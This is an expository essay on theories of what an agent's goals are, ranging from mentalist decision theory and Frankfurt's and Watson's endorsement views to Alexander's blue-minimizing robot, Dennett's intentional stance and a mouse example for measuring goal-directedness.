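Thoma argues that mentalists attribute the wrong kind of attitude to people. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when both are available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. The flatmate explains each choice by a desire for something simple, such as tasting coffee or being calm. Thoma calls these attitudes "coarse-grained".

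A decision theorist cannot use "coffee" and "tea" as the options, because no strict preference between them fits both mornings. Thoma is not indifferent either, since she would have made the same choices even if her flatmate had misplaced the drink she wanted. The theorist therefore has to describe the outcomes in more detail, for example as "drinking coffee on a day with no important meeting". To cover other mornings, the description may also have to mention whether the milk is running low, she is in a hurry or she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

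If preferences are states of mind, Thoma must have an attitude towards each of these detailed outcomes. But on an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of coffee. She has never considered the full description, and may form a view about it only if someone asks. She cites evidence that people typically make up such detailed preferences on the spot.

A mentalist could reply that the agent weighs the details unconsciously, since she would not have made coffee if there had been a meeting. Thoma accepts that some process in the agent's mind may weigh them, but thinks it could produce the choice directly, without first producing a detailed preference.

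Even a detailed preference doesn't explain much about a choice. Suppose a child swaps one trading card for another and, when we ask why, says "because I preferred it." That doesn't tell us whether the child found the new card prettier, needed it to complete a set or thought it would help in a game. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card wouldn't tell us which of its features mattered to the child.

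A person also does not need a detailed preference to act rationally. Thoma intends to drink coffee. She may know that making it will delay her by five minutes, but she does not intend the delay. If coffee best serves her desires, she can rationally choose it without comparing the complete outcomes. A mentalist decision theory would therefore apply only to people who deliberate unusually thoroughly.

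An impulse is a coarse attitude. The viewer feels drawn to the show rather than to a detailed outcome such as "a second episode on a Thursday with a report due at five and a colleague waiting for it". Thoma does not deny that desires with simple objects can have strengths. But a decision theorist's model assigns utilities to detailed outcomes, so those utilities cannot simply be the strengths of the viewer's impulses and other everyday desires.

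Hausman replies that the theorist needs to add only as much detail as the case requires. Distinguishing coffee when nerves don't matter from coffee when they do is enough to explain the two mornings, and people surely have attitudes to both. If Thoma later drinks tea because of a sore throat, the model will fail, but it will also fail for a theorist who identifies preferences with choices.

This defence works well for small models, because the viewer can easily have an attitude to "a second episode when there is work to finish". It works less well for a utility function that covers everything the viewer might face. Someone who drinks tea while they have a sore throat has chosen tea-with-a-sore-throat even if they never thought about that combination, but they can't so easily have an attitude to it without having thought about it.

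Hausman's argument is stronger when it concerns choices that nobody has made. For example, he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If his preference is defined as what he would choose, then a claim about it is a prediction, which must be based on his present disposition to choose one of them if he believed he faced the choice. Hausman regards such a disposition as itself a mental preference.

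### What a role commits us to

Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, raises a different difficulty for accounts like Dietrich and List's. In his example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85. The model therefore predicts that she will prefer Aerosmith for certain to the first gamble, the first gamble to the second, and the second to Beyoncé for certain.

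A functionalist adds that some unspecified physical states of Eve play the roles of these two utilities and the probability. For instance, the company Eve has kept might raise her utility for Aerosmith, which then affects what she chooses. Clarke asks which collections of physical states can count as a utility. If any collection can, we can take all the states that the relevant circumstances produce in Eve, however little they have in common, and call them "a utility of 100 for Aerosmith". The claim that she has this utility then adds almost nothing to a list of what she would choose in which circumstances, so a behaviourist could accept it.

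Functionalists could avoid this by being stricter, for example by requiring that the states all occur in one region of the brain. But then they would be making a risky claim that only measurements of the brain could support, and they adopted functionalism partly to avoid such claims.

The same problem affects the viewer's craving. If "an impulse of strength 3" refers to whatever physical states precede pressing play, the impulse does not explain why the viewer pressed play. We could say that the craving also makes the viewer disappointed when the stream cuts out. That would give us more to test, though Clarke expects his argument to extend to many such cases.

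Clarke adds that if utilities are genuine variables, someone could in principle change each of them. They could, for example, make a shopper rank 100 apples first, then 2, 3, 0 and 1, and 99 last. He finds it somewhat implausible that anyone's choices are so malleable. A functionalist might answer that the utilities of 99 and 100 apples both depend on how much the shopper likes apples, so nobody could change them separately. But that answer makes a simple liking for apples the real cause of the choices, much as Thoma says.

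### Describing a regretted impulse and giving advice about it

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, proposes that the right interpretation depends on what we use the theory for. The mental interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but the behavioural one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose.

The behavioural reading makes it easier to justify advising people to maximise expected utility. If utility only represents preferences, anyone who meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions already maximises expected utility, so the advice is just to keep one's preferences consistent. If utility is a strength of desire that exists independently of preferences, we need a further argument for choosing by the average strength instead of, say, playing safe.

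Now suppose the viewer watches the second episode and regrets it. The mental reading describes this well, as a craving that grew until it outweighed the desire to finish the work and then faded. It also suggests waiting five minutes as a remedy, since a craving that fades quickly may be gone by then. On the behavioural reading, the viewer's ranking reversed twice, but that gives us no reason to expect that waiting would help.

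It is harder to give advice with a theory that requires only that preferences be consistent at a given moment. Just after the first episode, the viewer's ranking is consistent and puts two episodes first, so the theory gives no reason against pressing play. This ranking conflicts with the one from the start of the break, but the theory doesn't determine which of them the viewer should give up. A reviewer of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* summarises a related objection: a theory that infers preferences from choices can require agents to be consistent, but cannot restrict what they choose in a new situation. A viewer who meets a new distraction could give in or resist without contradicting any earlier choice.

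Okasha's proposal can meet this objection if consistency is only one part of good advice, but strength of desire does not supply the missing part. Even if we could measure the craving and the later regret on one scale, a strong enough craving would outweigh the regret, and the advice would be to keep watching. The viewer might accept that the craving was stronger and still think it should have counted for less.

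## The view that only endorsed desires are goals

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear anything, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Quinn denied that this disposition gives the man any reason to turn on radios, even a weak one.

The man prefers radios to be on if we go by his choices, and he desires it if we count whatever motivates him as a desire. He may also be resourceful, looking for a socket when a radio has come unplugged and going out for new batteries when the old ones are flat. He keeps working towards the same outcome as circumstances change, which is how we would normally recognise a goal. Yet he can see no point in any of it. A bare disposition can be very steady and flexible without its object mattering to the person who has it.

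Someone who thinks that strength of desire settles what an agent wants can reply that the man has no real desire, only an elaborate reflex, because real desires usually bring some prospect of pleasure or make their objects seem attractive. This reply is fair, and it lets many ordinary impulses count as desires. In *On the Rational Impotence of Urges*, Simon Rippon points out that people can easily endorse an afternoon's urge for ice cream, because ice cream tastes nice, whereas an urge to swallow a harmless stone gives nobody a reason to swallow one. The viewer's craving for a second episode is more like the urge for ice cream. But an addict can expect pleasure from a drug and still reject the craving, so the radio man must lack more than the prospect of pleasure.

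Some philosophers think a desire gives a person a goal only if the person approves of the desire. On this endorsement view, a viewer on a coffee break who feels pulled towards a second episode, but doesn't approve of that desire, has the goal of finishing the work. The pull is an obstacle to that goal, not a competing goal.

### Three addicts

The best-known source of this view is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt starts from the fact that people can want to have, or not to have, particular desires. A desire to take a drug is a first-order desire, and a desire to be rid of that desire is a second-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the desire that moves someone to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a "second-order volition".

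A second-order desire need not be a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug to understand the patients better, but never want to act on the craving, and might even lock the drugs away beforehand to avoid doing so.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, and he struggles to do so, but he always takes the drug. Frankfurt thinks the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own by siding with it, and withdraws from the desire for the drug. The addict can then meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take it.

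A second addict has the same physical condition and may have the same two conflicting desires, but he does not care which of them moves him to act. Frankfurt calls an agent like this a "wanton". The wanton addict may deliberate at length about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and he thinks adults sometimes act wantonly too.

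A third addict is delighted to be addicted. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. He couldn't resist the craving if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he has made it his own and may be responsible for acting on it.

All three addicts might take the same dose at the same hour, with equally strong cravings. On the endorsement view, only the willing addict has taking the drug as a goal. Frankfurt does not say this. He was writing about free will and what it is to be a person, and he accepts that both of the unwilling addict's desires are, in a literal sense, the addict's own. The endorsement view adds to his account the claim that people's goals are the things they want and endorse wanting. It awkwardly implies that the wanton has no goal at all, even if he spends a week planning how to get the drug.

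### Wanting and valuing

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. In Watson's view, the player gives no value to hurting his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. The desire therefore gets no positive entry in the table of values he uses to decide what to do.

Watson illustrates the difference between no weight and a small weight with two men who avoid sex. One has decided that celibacy will make his life more fulfilling, but still thinks he has given up something worthwhile. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he has given up anything.

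An unsatisfied desire can still be unpleasant, which gives a person a reason to get rid of it. Satisfying the desire is one way to do this, but Watson also mentions tranquillisers and cold showers. If a cold shower would work just as well, the unpleasantness gives them no reason to value what they desire.

He describes a person as having two systems. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with the person's beliefs, produce judgements about what is best to do. The motivational system consists of whatever moves the person to act. The two overlap a good deal because valuing something involves being disposed to pursue it, but they can differ.

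The earlier figures for a viewer with an impulse of strength 3 show how the two can differ. The impulse adds to what moves the viewer, but not to what the viewer values:

| | Stop now | Watch on |
|---|---|---|
| What the viewer values | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.4 × 10 + 3 = 7 |
| What moves the viewer | 9 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

The viewer judges it best to stop watching but continues anyway. We need the lower row to predict this behaviour, but on the endorsement view, the viewer's goals are in the upper row.

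Watson thinks appetites can contribute to what a person values. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and most would think it a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals. Similarly, the viewer can welcome the urge to watch the show during a coffee break, since a break spent on a programme they didn't care about would be dull. The viewer can still reject that urge once the break should be over.

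Watson also recognises that a desire can temporarily change what someone is inclined to call good. After the first episode, the viewer may sincerely say that a second would be worth it. Watson therefore identifies people's values with what they would say is good in a cool moment, without deceiving themselves. This works for the viewer, but it is less clear how it applies to the woman who changes her mind about an epidural during labour, because she was calmer beforehand but knew less about the pain.

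Philosophers also dispute whether endorsement can cancel an impulse or only outweigh it. Rippon discusses an argument by Regan Reitsma about Frankfurt's loving father, who has a sudden impulse to kill his son. Reitsma thinks that if love is just a set of desires, it can only outweigh the impulse, so to give the impulse no weight, the father needs a personal ideal of being a loving father, with rules that exclude such impulses from consideration. Rippon replies that the father could ask whether to keep the ideal. If the impulse has any weight in his answer, the ideal has not excluded it. If it has none, what he cares about already has an authority that impulses lack, and he doesn't need the ideal.

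### Preferring to prefer

Richard Jeffrey brought the unwilling addict into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). His example, which Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, summarises, is a heavy smoker with two preferences. If ">" means "is preferred to", they are:

smoking > abstaining

(preferring abstaining to smoking) > (preferring smoking to abstaining)

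These rankings are consistent because the upper line compares two things the smoker might do, and the lower line compares two states of mind the smoker might be in. The smoker would be inconsistent only if they ranked the same pair in opposite orders.

We can check this by finding numbers that fit both lines. In Jeffrey's decision theory, anything that might be true has a utility, which is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely they are. The following figures are illustrative:

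| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking and smokes | 72% | 6 |
| Prefers smoking but abstains | 18% | 2 |
| Prefers abstaining and abstains | 9% | 10 |
| Prefers abstaining but smokes | 1% | 0 |

The best outcome is to abstain without a struggle. The averages are:

Smoking: (72 × 6 + 1 × 0) / 73 ≈ 5.9

Abstaining: (18 × 2 + 9 × 10) / 27 ≈ 4.7

Preferring abstaining: (9 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 9

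Preferring smoking: (72 × 6 + 18 × 2) / 90 = 5.2

The agent prefers smoking (utility 5.9) to abstaining (4.7), but would rather have a preference for abstaining (9) than a preference for smoking (5.2). A single utility function fits both preferences, so they are consistent.

Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued in 2018 that the model fails all the same, because plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the preferences it actually has. An argument for this conclusion can start from three premises:

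- The agent values a preference only for the choices it would lead to.
- Whichever preference the agent had, it would choose accordingly.
- The agent judges those choices by the preferences it has now.

If a smoker thinks smoking is better, expects preferring smoking to lead to smoking, and expects preferring abstaining to lead to abstaining, then the smoker must also think it better to prefer smoking. Someone who accepts all three premises therefore can't be like Jeffrey's smoker, who prefers smoking but would rather prefer abstaining.

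Sören Halldén's 1980 work, which Ji also discusses, illustrates the same point. Halldén imagined a patient whose brain surgery will remove either the ability to prefer water to petrol or the ability to prefer orange juice to grape juice. The patient chooses to keep the preference for water, because far more depends on it. Halldén concluded that a preference is worth the difference in value between the two things it ranks. If we extend this rule to preferences the agent lacks, every agent will approve of its own preferences. For someone who values smoking at 6 and abstaining at 2, preferring smoking is worth 4 and preferring abstaining is worth −4.

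The most doubtful premise is that preferences matter only for the choices they lead to. In the table, abstaining is worth 10 to a smoker who wants to abstain and 2 to one who doesn't. People also care about what others prefer, apart from what they do. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) opens with a husband asking his wife why she didn't just tell him to do the dishes, and she answers that he should want to do them.

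Rejecting that premise saves Jeffrey's smoker, but it leaves us unable to tell from a ranking of preferences alone which ones the agent endorses. An agent can prefer to have a preference without endorsing it. If someone offered the smoker a large sum to enjoy cigarettes even more, the smoker might well prefer to have that preference without approving of it at all. Frankfurt's doctor also wants to have a craving without endorsing it.

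We could instead reject the premise that the agent judges everything by its present preferences. Ji's 2025 model does this by separating the person who chooses from the person who evaluates the choice, though they may be the same individual. The evaluator has an ideal ranking of options, *v*, and scores the choice of *x* from a menu *A* as follows:

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*A*))

Here *r*(*A*) is the option on the menu that the evaluator compares the choice with. Let *v* be 1 for abstaining and 0 for smoking. If the evaluator compares each choice with the best option, abstaining scores 0 and smoking scores −1, so the smoker can feel guilt but no pride. If it compares each choice with the worst option, abstaining scores 1 and smoking scores 0, so the smoker can feel pride but no guilt. Both versions favour abstaining, however much the smoker craves a cigarette. Ji's evaluator can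 disapprove of the smoker's preference, but only because the model has a separate ideal ranking, which serves much the same function as Watson's valuational system.

### What a second-order preference is a reason for

Donald Bruckner argued in 2011 that even a genuine second-order preference bears only on actions that change or preserve the agent's preferences, not on actions aimed at ordinary ends. If the viewer would prefer to be content with one episode, that may be a reason to give up the series for something less gripping, but according to Bruckner it is not a reason to close the laptop now.

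Bruckner denies that second-order preferences override first-order ones or add weight to the first-order preferences they favour. Someone who prefers to save their money might idly wish they preferred to spend it, but it would be odd if that wish gave them a reason to go shopping. In an example from A. C. W. Bethel, a person wants a Porsche but also wants to be free of such desires. This person could reasonably conclude that they should get rid of the second-order desire, because it is spoiling their fun.

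A defender of endorsement could answer that the two sorts of action are often the same. If watching a second episode every afternoon strengthens the habit, then closing the laptop is also a way to change what the viewer will prefer tomorrow. But this answer doesn't apply to a temptation that will never return.

A better reply uses Bruckner's own distinction between a mere second-order preference and a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference. Someone can idly wish to enjoy spending without having judged, on reflection, that spending would be better. If endorsement means such a judgement, Bruckner's argument does not refute the endorsement view, but the view can then no longer rest on second-order preferences alone.

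### Who endorses the endorser?

Watson had already asked why second-order volitions should have any special authority. They are desires too, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to first-order ones. If the unwilling addict's wish to refrain needs the support of a second-order volition, this volition seems to need the support of a third-order one, and so on without end.

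Frankfurt anticipated the problem. In his example, someone wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work. Frankfurt says that this decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire. If asked whether they want to want to want to concentrate, the person can properly answer that the question doesn't arise.

Watson finds the appeal to decisive commitment either arbitrary or beside the point. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to consider desires of still higher orders, it is arbitrary to stop there. If the commitment is what matters, people could commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thinks they usually do this, asking what is most worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

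Frankfurt's developed view, as Rippon describes it, also requires the agent to be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning the agent has no inclination to change it. This stops the regress, because the absence of an inclination is not another desire that needs support. But an addict might lose any inclination to change through exhaustion, and we would hesitate to call that endorsement.

Watson's own account stops the regress more convincingly. People can reject one of their values only from the standpoint of others that they keep, so nobody can reject all of them at once. Watson admits that some people have more than one standpoint, and suspects that when the split is severe enough, they have none.

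Appealing to what someone would endorse under ideal conditions brings the regress back in another form. As *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out, theorists typically define these conditions as rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to think. But treating preferences formed this way as authoritative is itself a preference about preferences, and someone who trusts a first reaction more than a week of reflection may not share it.

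The economist David George offers a more practical answer, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) summarises. George uses a person's second-order preferences to judge whether a change of preference has made them better off. He argues that changes of preference are mostly first-order, and that we can still make such judgements when second-order preferences also change, as long as they don't change in step with the first-order ones. The viewer meets this condition if the wish to be content with one episode survives the craving, but someone who comes to approve of a drug as the craving for it grows does not.

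### Oil changes and other dull steps

Endorsement must have some influence on behaviour, or people could acquire goals just by announcing them. Watson accepts that never being inclined to act on an alleged value, even in suitable circumstances, would count against someone's having it. This still allows a person to hold a value and often fail to act on it.

Anna Salamon's *Urges vs. Goals* (2012), which describes the student Joe, defends people who often fail. Salamon defines urges as concrete emotional pulls, such as wanting a cup of hot cocoa, and goals as the things we tell ourselves we are aiming at when we think and plan in words. By this definition, someone can have a goal that barely affects what they do. She thinks goals become detached from reality more easily than urges do, and has seen people react by trying to live by their urges alone.

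Salamon argues that this can't work, because long projects include steps that nobody feels like taking. When she gets into her car, she has an urge for it to run properly. But without planning, taking it for an oil change would never be what she most wanted to do. Keeping a job, or learning a skill whose rewards come slowly, involves many such steps.

Failing to take such steps also doesn't show that an ideal is fake. Salamon observes that people are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as for their parents, but we don't conclude that they don't care about surviving. They would run from a tiger, and might well fight one to protect their parents, because in that situation the urge and the goal are closely connected. This is a good argument against inferring insincerity from neglect alone, though it doesn't show that any particular ideal is sincere.

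One commenter on the post objected that Salamon overstates the gap between goals and urges. Few people do exercises to attach urges to their goals, the commenter argued, so if goals had so little power to produce urges, most people would live like those who tried to do without goals. The commenter suggested that people have limited willpower and save it for the goals that matter most. Another commenter, who claimed to live mostly by urges, reported feeling an urge to clean when there was dirt underfoot, and was the one who took the family's cars for oil changes. This commenter had no job and relied on parents for other reasons to act.

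According to one reply in the discussion, much of the connection between urges and goals comes from other people. People wash so that nobody will notice a smell, and keep the house clean for fear of what visitors would think. This explains how someone can complete a long project without any special training. But it also means that many dull steps in ordinary life do come with an urge, so accepting the reply means accepting much of the objection.

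If approval from others matters so much, professed goals may serve mainly to win it. Salamon describes Sheila, who lives on loans from friends and insists she wants a job but doesn't try very hard to find one. Her friends might stop lending if she said anything else, and she may well believe what she tells them.

Salamon accepts that this happens but thinks people use status to explain too much, and argues in the same reply that people rarely plan well for status either. Most people who are unhappily single, for instance, do not systematically practise their social skills. Another commenter counters that people go to law school for status and have regular check-ups for their health, so long-term planning may be more common than Salamon suggests.

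A goal that someone first adopted to impress others can become a real one. A student who chose law to please a parent may spend ten years working towards a career in it. A better test for Sheila would be whether she would accept a job if her friends could never find out about the offer.

### Huckleberry Finn and the chemistry student

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim from men hunting runaways. He blames this on his own weakness. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself while travelling with him, and he acts on that perception even though he could not give it as a reason. If only endorsed desires are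 goals, turning Jim in was Huck's goal, and protecting him was an impulse that kept him from achieving it.

Watson's account can explain part of this. He thinks upbringing can leave people with attitudes that resemble values but are not. Someone might still feel that divorce is wicked while seeing no justification for staying married. Huck's conscience may also be a product of his upbringing, but unlike the person in that example, he accepts its judgments and would probably repeat them in a cool moment.

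A defender of the endorsement view could also accept that turning Jim in was Huck's goal, but a terrible one, because the view is about what people's goals are, not whether they should pursue them.

This answer is less satisfying for another of Arpaly's examples. Emily has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless and sad, and loses her motivation. She is responding to features of her situation that, given her beliefs and desires, are good reasons to leave, but she doesn't recognise them as reasons. She leaves, and thinks she is being irrational. Her restlessness is a better guide to what she wants than her considered judgement.

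Many people seem to share Arpaly's attitude to such cases. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe 2024) describes a student who feels drawn to one subject but believes, on reflection, that she should study another. When neither option seems especially good or bad, as here, most people regard the unreflective desire as closer to the student's true self.

Knobe also reverses the usual addict case. Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it. People tend to regard the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe concludes that in the ordinary addict case, people exclude the craving from the addict's true self because they think heroin is bad, not because the addict rejects the craving.

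A person's true self and their goals may differ. Someone could say that the doctorate was Emily's goal but never suited who she really was. Still, much of the endorsement view's appeal comes from the example of the unwilling addict, and that example supports the view much less if our reaction to the addict depends on our opinion of heroin.

The endorsement view can accommodate Emily's case if it counts what people would endorse after understanding their situation better. She would presumably approve of leaving once she saw what was making her unhappy. But the view would then rely on approval she has never given, and until she understands her unhappiness, she can't know any better than an observer what she would approve of.

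## The view that an agent run by impulses has no goals to describe

The endorsement view assumes that someone like Emily has goals, even if she can't yet say what they are. People who look for an agent's goals in its choices or in the strength of its desires make the same assumption. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suspects that much of the time there is no goal to find.

### A robot that shoots at blue

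Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (LessWrong, 2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a short way, sweeps the camera around and averages the colour of the pixels. If the image contains enough blue, it stops and fires at the blue area, then moves on. Anyone watching would say that the robot's goal is to get rid of blue objects.

Now suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of something blue. On every visit, it fires through the hologram and leaves the projector alone. An agent that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. Next, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things.

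Alexander then gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence, which can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. The module concludes that its mission is to destroy blue. It understands how holograms work, but the robot keeps firing at them because the program doesn't use that knowledge. Once the lens is on, the horrified module wonders whether it only pretended to care about blue to impress potential allies, or whether the robot contains two agents, one for each colour. Anna Salamon, in Alexander's telling, advises it to learn techniques for staying focused on its goal. Alexander thinks there is some truth in all of these ideas, but that the basic mistake was to call the robot a blue-minimiser when it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

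We could try to rescue the goal by refining it, for example to "minimise whatever looks blue to the current camera, except in the case of holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means drawing a line that wiggles through every point on a graph but is useless for predicting the next one. If the robot later fires at a blue reflection in a mirror, the goal will need another exception, even though the original program already predicts that behaviour.

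Alexander thinks people are often like this robot. We can't predict one another by working out what each brain cell will do, so we ask what people are trying to achieve. We describe ourselves the same way, and are then puzzled when our behaviour doesn't serve our supposed goals. He describes a dieter who feels drawn to a cookie on the table, but would have no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop into their stomach. But a child who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one. Alexander infers that no part of the dieter is trying to bring about a world in which cookies get eaten.

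The button isn't a fair test, because it leaves out the taste. Many dieters would press a button that put a cookie on a plate in front of them. A better example is someone who keeps reaching for their phone when they know they left it at home. Knowing this doesn't stop them from reaching, just as the module's knowledge of holograms doesn't affect the laser.

### A utility function for any behaviour

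However strangely an agent behaves, we can always refine its supposed goal until it fits. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a general recipe. A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action, given everything it has done and observed so far. For any policy π, define this utility function:

*u*(history, action) = 1 if the action is the one π picks after that history, and 0 otherwise

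An agent that follows π scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so π is optimal whatever policy it is.

Consider a machine that twitches at random intervals, following a list of random numbers in its memory. In the first five seconds it twitches in the second and the fifth. The utility function then gives these scores:

| Behaviour | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 | Second 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
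| The machine's own pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Never twitching | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Twitching every second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The machine counts as a perfect maximiser, although no part of it compares these totals. If its list of numbers had been different, it would have twitched at other times, and a different utility function would have fitted it just as well. If we can choose any utility function, everything maximises one, so saying that an agent does so doesn't rule out any behaviour.

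The recipe needs a change if the twitches are truly random, for instance because radioactive decay triggers them. Suppose the machine has a one in ten chance of twitching each second. For this behaviour to be optimal, twitching and keeping still must have equal utility, since otherwise the machine would do better to twitch all the time or never to twitch. But if they have equal utility, every other pattern of twitching is optimal too. McGregor, timorl and Virgo report a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and prove it in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). The result is that we can describe any system as pursuing some goal, but only a system without randomness can be the single best way of pursuing one.

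### When a goal is the better prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter standard. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predict that it will act to satisfy those wants.

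Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. The stance works for people almost all the time and, more modestly, for clams and thermostats. Dennett also mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by thinking of lightning as wanting the best path to the ground.

We can predict the blue-shooting robot's behaviour with the intentional stance until the hologram appears, and with the design stance throughout. Ronny Fernandez makes this comparison more precise in a LessWrong post, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*. The post replies to Rohin Shah, who used a twitching robot to argue that an AI system could maximise a utility function without having goals. Fernandez agrees, but suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour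 does so by modelling it as a maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict a robot that twitches constantly. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which twitch was best would be longer and no more accurate. A chess computer's moves, however, are usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

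One difficulty is that the best way to predict something depends on who is predicting it. Shah replies that many of his relatives, who have no better model of a laptop, treat theirs as if it had goals. Measuring program length removes some of this dependence, but the length still varies with the programming language. There is a limit to how much the lengths can differ between any two languages, but for a device as simple as the robot, that limit could be larger than the difference we want to measure.

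*The intentional stance* presents Dennett's example of Martians who know far more than we do and can predict every human movement from physics, so they might not need to attribute goals to people at all. Dennett thinks they would still miss something objective, because only the intentional stance picks out certain patterns in what people do. If a viewer's television loses its connection and she finishes the episode on her phone, a Martian could calculate her finger movements on both devices without noticing that they were two ways to see the same ending.

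Jonathan Bennett uses this kind of pattern as a test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat fails the test because one mechanism accounts for everything we might explain by its "wanting" a warm room. The robot fails for the same reason, but Quinn's radio man, who fetches new batteries when the old ones are flat, passes easily.

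Bennett's test and Fernandez's can give different results if they examine different things. In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagines replacing the robot with one that behaves identically but works differently. The new robot represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, expects any blue cell it shoots to change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It has a goal written into it, though that goal is about its grid. We could not tell the two robots apart by observing their behaviour, so if we think only one of them has a goal, we must look inside them.

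### Outcomes instead of actions

The trivial utility function works because it rewards the action itself. If utility can depend only on outcomes, many kinds of behaviour no longer maximise any utility function. Afriat's test already has this restriction, since it assigns utility to bundles of coffee and biscuits. The buyer who took the more expensive bundle on both days fails the test, but would pass if the function could also reward "buying two coffees on Tuesday" for its own sake. Similarly, if all that matters is how much blue there is in the world, shooting at a hologram for the tenth time achieves nothing.

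This restriction is too strict for some ordinary goals. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot would not be satisfied with taking a cable car to the summit. This person's utility function has to depend on how they got there, and the more of an agent's history we let it depend on, the closer it comes to the trivial function.

Describing an agent's goals can also become trivial because of the beliefs we attribute to it. McGregor and timorl, with Virgo, let an observer choose both the goal and the world the agent supposedly thinks it is in. They point out that we can then describe any system without randomness as believing that it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success. For example, the twitching machine might want a safe to open and believe that a single mistimed twitch would lock it for ever. The restriction doesn't rule this out, because an open safe is an outcome.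 McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, but acknowledge that their framework can't rank it below a more natural one. We need some independent reason to think the agent has the belief, as we did with Sam and the wasabi.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

Having a goal might also be a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

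Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and goes one way or the other. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We first need to know how often a mouse with this goal would choose each direction. MacDermott and colleagues allow for different levels of competence:

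*P*(action) is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of the action)

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it takes the better option more and more reliably. This formula assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single decision among *n* possible actions, the score is then:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log *P*(action taken) − log(1/*n*)]

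Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives the cheese an 80% chance, which requires β = log 2. Using natural logarithms, the average for this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The same formula gives these scores for other mice:

| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese |
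|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes either way at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
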